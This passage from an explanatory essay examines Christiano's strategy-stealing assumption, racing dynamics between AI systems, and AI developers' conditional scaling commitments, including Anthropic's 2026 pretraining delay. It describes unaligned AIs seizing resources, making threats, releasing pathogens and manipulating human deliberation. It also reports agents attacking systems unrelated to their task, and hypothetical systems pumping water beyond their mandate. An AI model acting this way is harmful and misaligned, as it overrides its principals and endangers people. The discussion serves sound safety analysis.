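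Proof may be easier with AI systems, which can log every action with its time and place. But B's owner would keep B's logs, much as Ghana held most of the information about its own wells. Somalia lost partly because it couldn't show where the drilling had happened. A council could avoid that result by requiring logs in advance and, where entries are missing, making B's owner prove that B did nothing wrong.

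## A proposal to keep people's share of influence while they deliberate

If A waits while B buys up the farmers' quotas, A's owner ends up weaker even if the council later rules fairly. Courts deal with this by restraining B. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) instead considers whether the side that waits could keep up with the side that acts.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers the decision about what people want for the long-run future, which is much larger than the one about a district's water. People may need generations to make it. In the meantime, unaligned AIs, which pursue goals that people don't share, could be gathering money, computers and allies.

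The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. For example, if an unaligned AI makes money by trading, an AI that serves people can do the same and pay the profits to them. The name comes from a proof technique in game theory, and "stealing" a strategy here means copying it.

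Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. Money and computing power are much more flexible than a factory that can make only one product. In the comments under the post, Christiano explains that the instruction to the AI would be something like making money and ensuring that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than starting a car company.

### A baseline that moves with the others

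Suppose people's systems hold 60 units of influence and other systems hold 40. The other systems' influence then doubles three times, to 320. If people's systems gain none in that time, people's share falls from 60% to about 16% (60 of 380 units). If their influence also doubles three times, people have 480 of 800 units, which is still 60%.

People lose nothing in the first case when measured against a frozen baseline of 60 units, because they still have what they started with. They also lose nothing against a predicted baseline, which describes what happens if their systems do nothing. Christiano's proposal amounts to a baseline defined by relative share. To keep that share, people's systems have to add 420 units, which an impact penalty like those used in the gridworlds would count as a very large side effect.

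This baseline preserves people's power to choose later but not any particular state of the world, so it is unsuitable for whatever is being decided. If A matched B's pumping, A's owner would keep its share of the water, but the council would have little left to rule on. A could sensibly protect only its owner's share of general-purpose resources, such as money, and only if it gained them without touching the reservoir or the quotas.

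Two AI systems can also use incompatible baselines for their owners' shares. If system A measures from January, when its owner held 60%, and system B measures from March, when its owner had risen to 50%, the two are trying to secure 110% between them. The same can happen if one counts money and the other counts computers. A joint baseline would need both systems to use the same date and the same measure.

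The next table extends the example to two kinds of imperfect copying. The others double in every period.

| How people's systems grow | Share after 3 periods | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They double every period | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| They start one period late, then double | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| They grow by 90% every period | 56% | 47% | 35% |
| They stand still | 16% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

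Starting late causes people a large, one-time loss of influence, while growing slightly more slowly causes a loss that is small at first but keeps adding up for as long as the growth lasts. Many of the arguments about the proposal depend on which of these losses people should expect.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Christiano builds on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total, and the rules treat all players alike. Taylor proved that a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average if it knows the other players' strategies.

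To see how the proof works, suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition against the last one. Each of the 99 independently copies the outsider's strategy, so by symmetry all 100 players can expect the same share. The coalition therefore gets 99% on average and the outsider gets 1%.

If the coalition has 60 players and its opponents have 40, it can form only one group of 40 that copies them. That group does as well as the opponents, but the other 20 players might get nothing, so the theorem guarantees the coalition only half. A comment under Taylor's post points out that no better general guarantee is possible.

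A small game shows why. Five players hold one token each and choose red or blue. Those who chose the more common colour give up their tokens, and the other players divide them equally. Three of the players cooperate, so they start with 60% of the tokens. The other two always choose different colours. If the three all choose the same colour, they lose all their tokens. Their best reply is to split two against one, which leaves them with 2.5 of the 5 tokens, or 50%.

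The constant 60% in the growth example therefore depends on influence growing at the same rate whoever holds it, which the theorem doesn't establish. The theorem also guarantees nothing to a minority. Taylor gives an example of a game in which any majority can take almost everything, so people whose systems held 40 units could not rely on this argument.

Copying is harder outside such games, because a good move depends on the player's circumstances. For example, A's owner can't use B's contract with a particular farmer. Taylor suggests that a coalition would have to copy a general method for turning circumstances into resources, and sees no obvious way to extract it from another agent's behaviour.

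### Where the assumption may fail

Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail, several of which matter especially for people who are still deliberating.

The first is that alignment may be difficult. If developers can make an AI serve people only by making it slower or less capable, people's systems are in the third row of the table. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes this disadvantage from another that would remain even if alignment didn't make an AI slower or less capable. An AI that refuses to lie or steal because its users object may lose to one that does both. An AI that asks before each important step has a similar disadvantage, because it will miss some opportunities.

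Christiano also worries that people are fragile. They need food and clean air, and an unaligned AI may not. It could release a pathogen that kills people but leaves its own computers running, and people's own AI systems would have no equivalent attack. A first strike raises a similar problem, because copying a strategy doesn't help people who have already lost to it. The assumption requires only that people have an equally good strategy available, but they may have to use it before they see their rival's.

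Threats are another difficulty, because Taylor's theorem is about dividing a fixed total, and a real conflict can destroy much of what the parties are competing for. Suppose an unaligned AI with 40 units demands 20 of people's 60 and threatens a war that would leave each side with a tenth of what it has. People keep 40 units if they give in, and 6 if they refuse and the war happens. The war would leave the AI with only 4 units, so people might reasonably doubt the threat if the AI valued its units as they value theirs. The threat would be harder to doubt if the AI cared little about the destruction. People could not copy the strategy, because they would not want to carry out such a threat. Any system willing to gamble with everybody's survival gains a similar advantage.

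Persuasion matters most while a decision is pending. If people's systems will eventually do whatever people decide, a rival can change what people want instead of capturing the systems. People's share would stay at 60%, but they would use it for the rival's goals. Copying the rival's tactics makes this worse. If B floods the council with misleading messages and A responds in kind, neither owner loses influence to the other, but two systems are now misleading the council.

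Christiano returned to this problem in a later essay, *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, and found no fully satisfactory answer. People need to talk to each other to learn and to settle their differences, but every conversation also gives them a chance to manipulate each other. They could deliberate in separate groups for a time, although each group might distrust the others when they met again. They could also agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, before anyone becomes much better at manipulating than the rest.

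### Can an AI defer to people and still keep up?

The most detailed early criticism came from Wei Dai, a computer scientist, in the comments on Christiano's post. Dai objected that "assumption" was a misleading name for a goal. Dai argued that the goal was worth pursuing only if keeping their share of influence would get people most of what they want, and if it was not too hard to achieve. Otherwise, researchers might do better to help governments coordinate against unaligned AIs. Christiano replied that the word described a premise for arguments about particular AI designs, and agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

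Dai also questioned how harmless a one-time loss would be. Unaligned AIs may care more about the distant future than people do, and Christiano had accepted that this could give them a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Suppose people spend half of their 60 units on present needs and the AIs save all 40 of theirs. People's share of what is saved drops to 30 out of 70, or 43%, and stays there if both sides then grow equally fast. Dai argued that people might later wish they had saved more, after losing much of what they could have had.

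The deeper disagreement was about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people direct and correct it. Dai argued that an AI which respects its users' wishes will also defer to their mistakes, and will do worse than one that plans for itself. For example, if the users don't understand a rival's subtle strategy, they won't approve copying it.

Christiano answered that users need not understand the strategy. In the short term, he said, they want to gain resources and stay in control of them, if they think about it, and the AI could judge which resources are useful as well as any unaligned AI could. Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment. Dai suspected that the claim of safety relied on this narrow meaning and the claim of competitiveness on the broad one. Christiano said the systems that serve narrow wishes were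 only a step in building the AI that people would eventually use.

That answer allows an AI to keep up only if its users delegate a great deal. An AI that needs the council's consent for every investment would fall behind B, while one with a general instruction to preserve its owner's position could make thousands of choices nobody had reviewed. Its owner would be relying on the AI's alignment while people were still deciding how far to trust it.

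### The debate in 2025

*Gradual Disempowerment* revived the argument by claiming that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI setting out to seize power. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, defends something close to Christiano's position. People would still own the capital after they stopped earning wages, and aligned AIs could invest it for them. If AIs own nothing, all income goes to people and their share stays constant. If AIs earn wages, governments can tax them.

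Davidson expects a few people to end up with most of the human share, since only a small fraction of people own much capital. This is a weakness in any baseline defined by share. Such a baseline preserves whatever distribution existed when the waiting began, and people as a group could keep 60% of all influence while most of them had none. The people without influence would have little say in the decision that the share was supposed to protect.

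Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that even if every AI did what its user wanted, people would voluntarily hand over more and more power, and AIs would come to control a growing share of the world's resources. Christiano raised a related worry in 2019, that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

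Davidson argues that people who want to keep power will refuse to give it away, but he also constructs the strongest case he can against that argument. In this case, each person gains on their neighbours by using an AI that keeps something for itself. Suppose ten people hold 6 units each. A careful investor turns 6 units into 9. A careless one uses an AI that turns 6 into 15 and keeps 5 for its own purposes, which leaves the investor with 10. If everyone is careful, people hold all 90 units. If everyone is careless, each person is richer and keeps up with the other nine, but people hold only 100 of the 150 units and AIs hold the remaining third.

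Davidson considers this less likely than a takeover by misaligned AI or by a small group of people, partly because people would have time to notice it and respond. That seems right if people can agree on what is happening, but in his pessimistic scenario many of them prefer AIs that play down the problem.

### Whether waiting turns into a race

If every waiting system protects its owner's share, the waiting period could become a race. Suppose A's owner holds 60 units, B's owner holds 40, and each system can either leave its owner's holdings unchanged or double them while the council deliberates. The table shows the share A's owner ends up with.

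| | B stands still | B doubles |
|---|---|---|
| A stands still | 60% | 43% |
| A doubles | 75% | 60% |

A's owner and B's owner each gain from doubling, whatever the other does. If both double, their shares are the same as if neither had, and they have spent money, land and electricity for nothing.

That result assumes that each system tries to get the largest share it can. A system that only tries to keep its share has no reason to double while the other stands still, so two such systems can both wait. But each may still expand because it predicts that the other will, as A and B did when they emptied the reserve tank.

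Measurement errors can also start a race. Suppose each system matches the growth rate it last observed in the other, but always overestimates that rate by 5 percentage points. If neither is growing at first, each grows by 5% in the first period, 10% in the second and 50% in the tenth, even though neither had growth as a goal.

The systems could avoid this by ignoring any apparent growth of 10% or less, to allow for the error. But if B knew about the allowance, it could grow by 5% in every period. A would measure that as 10% and not respond, and after ten periods A's share would have fallen from 60% to 48%. A better rule would also limit the total loss, so that A tolerates small errors but responds once its share has clearly dropped.

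Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. One is a wasteful race, such as an arms race, which all the parties would prefer to stop. They can stop it by coordinating if they can make credible commitments. Two owners who only want to keep their shares are in this position. They could promise to wait until the council rules and let an inspector read both sets of accounts.

Coordination fails against a rival that values expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like" and imagines a system that burns up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. It would have no reason to agree to avoid the waste, because it doesn't regard the waste as a loss. Copying it would mean burning the resources people wanted to keep. Less reflective or cautious agents could have a milder advantage of the same kind over people who wait in order to think.

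How much this matters depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Some people have told Carlsmith they are confident that defence would be easier in space, which would let people protect what they had without matching every expansion. Carlsmith is less sure, and concludes that the best futures probably require limits on competition, at least against such values. He also finds those limits frightening, because whoever enforced them would need great power and might use it to stop people from learning or changing course.

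In a later essay, Christiano mostly accepts that the race will happen. He thinks a full pause is a lot to ask, because it would have to stop any economic development that could give someone an advantage later. He would rather separate the race from the deliberation. People's AIs would earn money for them, defend them and shield them from the consequences of the race, while people took as long as they needed to decide.

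The essay also explains why the separation would be incomplete. Two people who start negotiating before they know who will be stronger have good reason to promise each other fair treatment. If they talk slowly while their AIs compete quickly, one may get far ahead before they agree and then have less reason to make that promise. Christiano suggests they could make a minimal agreement at the start, such as not finding out who is winning until they have settled the rest.

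He also sees a benefit in competition, because it holds back groups that reason badly. In an exchange about the essay, he contrasts a hopeful view, in which competition weeds out the few who go wrong, with a pessimistic one, in which nearly everyone goes wrong and only competition makes progress possible. He sees little evidence that permanent decline would be widespread. If the pessimistic view is right, giving people unlimited time to deliberate in safety would not lead them to a good decision.

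For the reservoir, a joint pause looks better than a managed race. Ten weeks is short, the council has authority over both owners, and it could freeze quota sales without halting the rest of the economy. Christiano's proposal makes more sense when a question may stay open for decades and nobody can stop the other side.

Even then, an owner who wants to expand can always say that a rival is about to, as AI companies do when they explain why they can't slow down. A's owner should therefore have to show that B's holdings have actually grown, and by how much, before A adds to its own. A should not be able to describe any increase beyond that amount as waiting, because it is an attempt to get ahead.

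## AI developers that hold back while rivals go on

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has to decide when to hold back while OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers keep building theirs. Unlike the AI systems A and B, it employs people who can explain its choices, and courts and investors can hold it to account. But it needs a baseline too, and if it treats its rivals' future actions as part of the status quo, its own models seem to add little risk and a pause seems to achieve little.

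The pending decision is also much vaguer than a council's ruling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower development would give it more time to deliberate. Nobody has set a date for the decision or settled which body will make it.

### From a fixed pledge to conditional promises

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. The company also promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It compared its own risk with an acceptable level, so it could apply this promise without forecasting what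 rivals would do.

A footnote in the October 2024 version of the pledge allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3, of 24 February 2026, made that exception the main structure. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in a post that day. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and governments had moved slowly. It might also be impossible for one company to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. The research institute RAND had judged that the highest standard of model security was not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security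 agencies.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for, and it changed its earlier promise on that basis.

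### What Anthropic promises in each scenario

Appendix A of the policy lists three scenarios in which Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically because AI is doing the research. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. For example, if models normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold.

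| What Anthropic must know about competitors | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, while Anthropic has one or soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
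| Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the first scenario, Anthropic's lead justifies the delay, but the lead shrinks as the delay goes on. If Anthropic is three months ahead and its rivals keep advancing, the promise to delay lasts three months at most, whether or not anyone has found the argument for safety. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise could hold for only about that long.

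The second scenario requires evidence about every competitor, which is harder to get when there are more of them. Suppose five rivals are close to a highly capable model, and Anthropic is 90% confident in the safeguards of each. If those judgments are independent, its confidence in all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to keep up with the other four.

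No row of the table applies when rivals have highly capable models and weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic feared when it rewrote the policy. The company still plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, log all critical development work and publish regular reports on its models' risks. In April, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it would strongly consider a pause in cases outside the table, but it makes no promise about when to stop in those cases.

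These conditions are no longer remote. Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its researchers believe that help from AI explains much of the speed-up. If that counts as a doubled rate of progress under the policy, Anthropic meets the first half of the first scenario. It almost certainly doesn't meet the second half, because it could hardly have clear evidence that no rival would get there soon. The second scenario looks no closer to being met. In September Amodei described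 how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for its reasoning when it goes ahead because others would create much the same danger. The definition refers to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and the word "unavoidably" makes rivals' conduct part of the baseline before anyone has tested whether it could change. The same reasoning failed in the coal-lease case, where the government assumed that other mines would replace all the coal.

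Anthropic has attached some conditions to this argument. If it plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. In the report, Anthropic has to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. Readers can then judge the risk against two baselines, one that includes the rivals and one that doesn't.

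### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

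OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it has evidence that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only once it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. This difference matters because AI companies keep most of the relevant facts secret. With no information about rivals, OpenAI's requirements would still apply, but neither of Anthropic's promises would. Anthropic has said that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

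Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 came closer to the position Anthropic later took. The company presented the measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Owners of waiting AI systems could write either kind of clause. Suppose A and B each promise to leave the reservoir alone if they have strong evidence that the other will. They keep the promise if both wait, but also if both pump because neither has enough evidence. With OpenAI's ordering, both would wait until one of them could show that the other was pumping, which is the better default for a system that is supposed to wait.

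### Does a lone pause leave the pace to the least careful?

The argument is right that a developer that stops for good can't study the newest models and loses much of its influence over companies and governments. A defender of the change, quoted in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, said that if Anthropic stopped training while others went ahead, it would have no real credibility to talk about risks. Transformer accepts this logic on its own terms but concludes that the original principle of not building what one can't confidently make safe is dead.

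Roger Dearnaley gave a rough numerical example in a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If Anthropic thinks fast development has an 80% chance of going well if it leads and a 60% chance if another developer does, then stopping alone lowers the chance by 20 percentage points, by its own estimate.

That calculation assumes that nobody reacts. Suppose that a slowdown which the others joined would raise the chance to 95%, and let q be the chance that they join. Stopping is better when

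0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80

which means when q is above 57%. A short pause risks much less. If a few weeks' delay lowered the chance only from 80% to 78% when nobody followed, the pause would be worth trying whenever q was above about 12%. The argument against a lone pause is therefore much stronger against stopping indefinitely than against a short delay that the company can end if nobody follows.

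Anthropic's history suggests that q isn't zero. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way that practices spread. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. Copying a policy document is much easier than pausing a training run, but it is hard to argue both that rivals respond strongly to Anthropic's example and that they would carry on unchanged if Anthropic stopped.

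A developer that pushes ahead can also lead its rivals to speed up. Amodei admits that being ahead makes a developer's example more powerful but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so induces others to join both races. If he is right, rivals race partly in response to Anthropic, so the company can't treat the forecast that they will race as a prediction of what they would do without it.

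The same doubt applies to China, the rival that US companies mention most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The developers train on the outputs of US models, reuse methods that US companies have already shown to work and pick up leaked ideas. ChinaTalk puts them about six or seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they couldn't do this.

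If US companies held each new model back for six months before release, Chinese developers would have no new US models to learn from in that time, so the gap might barely change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. These are estimates about companies that reveal little, and a Chinese developer might make progress without US models to learn from. Still, they give reason to doubt a baseline in which Chinese companies keep their present speed whatever US companies do.

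Another objection is that every company can make the same argument. Lawfare points out that each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If three companies each assign 80% to themselves and 60% to either of the others, at least two are wrong, yet all three continue. Lawfare's example is a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

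Standards can also fall gradually, even under a clause like OpenAI's that requires each company to keep its safeguards above its rival's. Suppose two companies both start with safeguards rated at 90 points. Neither can inspect the other's safeguards, so each underestimates them by 5 points and then sets its own 1 point above its estimate. The first company thinks the second is at 85 and drops to 86. The second then thinks the first is at 81 and drops to 82. After ten moves, one of them is at 50, and at every step the company that moved believed it was the more careful of the two. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation should make this less likely, but only if the companies let someone inspect their safeguards. Its test of overall risk offers less protection, because each step adds little to a danger that earlier steps have already increased.

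Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, defends it on different grounds. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals that a company may miss. He was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. His view has some merit, since a rigid rule set years ahead may fit the real danger badly. Anthropic's trouble measuring its thresholds is an example.

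Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rules. But people had relied on the promises when making important decisions, and he argues that withdrawing them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In a second post, he describes the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. This is a serious weakness in a document meant to influence rivals, because a company deciding whether to wait needs to predict what Anthropic will do, and a goal is much less useful for that than a rule.

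### The delay announced in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. WPXI reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

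Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic's delay is still unilateral. None of the scenarios in Appendix A seems to have required the delay, and Anthropic didn't make it conditional on anything its rivals did.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make the next generation more capable. During the wait, staff can use the model for security and safety research if the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

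Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, a period an agency could extend. He sees the wait as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helps make another. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he thinks only legislation can ensure widespread compliance.

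Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The length of the delay is measured against a predicted baseline, the schedule Anthropic would otherwise have followed, which only Anthropic knows. Outsiders do have some evidence that the delay is real, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a securities filing on 26 October, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough to resume.

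A rival that can't verify a pause has little reason to match it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point to Fortune (2026) about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, saying the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has taken one step towards this by giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. In his September essay, Amodei called such access the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

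### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the measures would delay dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the results as medians of wide ranges. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest model to make separate estimates for superintelligence.

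| Measure | Lifland's estimated delay | Gould and Bostock's estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

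The figure in the first row is so low because the model assumes that research and development continue. Anthropic confirms that its smaller-scale research has continued. Researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods and the company's existing models, then use the better methods in the January run. A 42-day delay therefore sets progress back by only 5–7% of that time, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

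Amodei calls the same six weeks very substantial because US developers are so close together. Both judgments can be true, because a company can temporarily lose much of its lead over a competitor without greatly changing the date when somebody builds a dangerous model.

The waiting periods do more because they recur and because they affect the research itself. While a new model sits idle, researchers carry on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model makes research k times as fast as the previous one did, and the company waits w days before using it. The time lost is then

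w × (1 − 1/k)

If k is 1.5, a 14-day wait loses about 4.7 days and a 60-day wait loses 20. After five generations of models, the total would be about 23 days or 100 days. The forecasters' model is far more detailed, but this simple calculation shows why each wait loses less than its full length and why the losses still add up. The loss grows as AI contributes more to research, because a larger k brings it closer to w.

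Some of the assumptions are generous. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, and the 14-day estimate assumes that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. If Anthropic waits alone, another company may reach the milestones first, and the delay to the world could be smaller. Even if every developer waits, the estimated delays fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland recommends longer waits and limits on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He would prefer to pause that research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

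These estimates suggest judging a pause by how much it changes the course of events, which can differ greatly from how long one activity stops. The owner of an AI system might promise not to start a new pump for six weeks, but if the system spends that time designing a faster one, the reservoir may be just as empty at the end.

### A yardstick for a common limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A common limit would give developers a shared baseline, so each could hold back at the same level of capability instead of guessing what the others were about to do.

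They need a way to measure that level. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gives the N tokens of a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Under Pachocki's proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) quote in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Lower perplexity means better prediction. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

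Pachocki himself names four difficulties, and the first is comparing different companies' models. Suppose two companies' models each give a passage a total probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so they predict it equally well. If one company's software divides the passage into 10 tokens, the perplexity is 2³, or 8. If the other's divides it into 15, the perplexity is 2², or 4, and that company appears to have crossed a limit of 5. Measuring per character would remove this discrepancy, but the companies would still have to agree on a test passage that neither had used in training.

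The other three difficulties are that perplexity is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice, that it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz finds evidence in OpenAI's own graph that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would not have caught that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now. Mowshowitz considers the measure useful despite its gaps.

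Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat, for example by training a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, which would raise its perplexity without making it much less capable. They analyse a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months, and conclude that it would be good but not as good as other ways to slow down. They would include perplexity limits as part of a larger set of rules.

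If a limit stopped a company from improving its pretraining, even an honest company would have a reason to put more work into the later stages of training, which the limit doesn't cover. Anthropic's researchers can similarly keep working while pretraining is on hold.

OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures. Pachocki, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, so its rivals now have to guess less about its pretraining. But developers would still have to agree on a limit and on who would judge whether they had reached the milestone for raising it. Some forms of coordination between competitors are also legally difficult without government support, as Amodei noted in September. A limit would bind only the developers that accepted it, so they would still need to forecast what the others would do.
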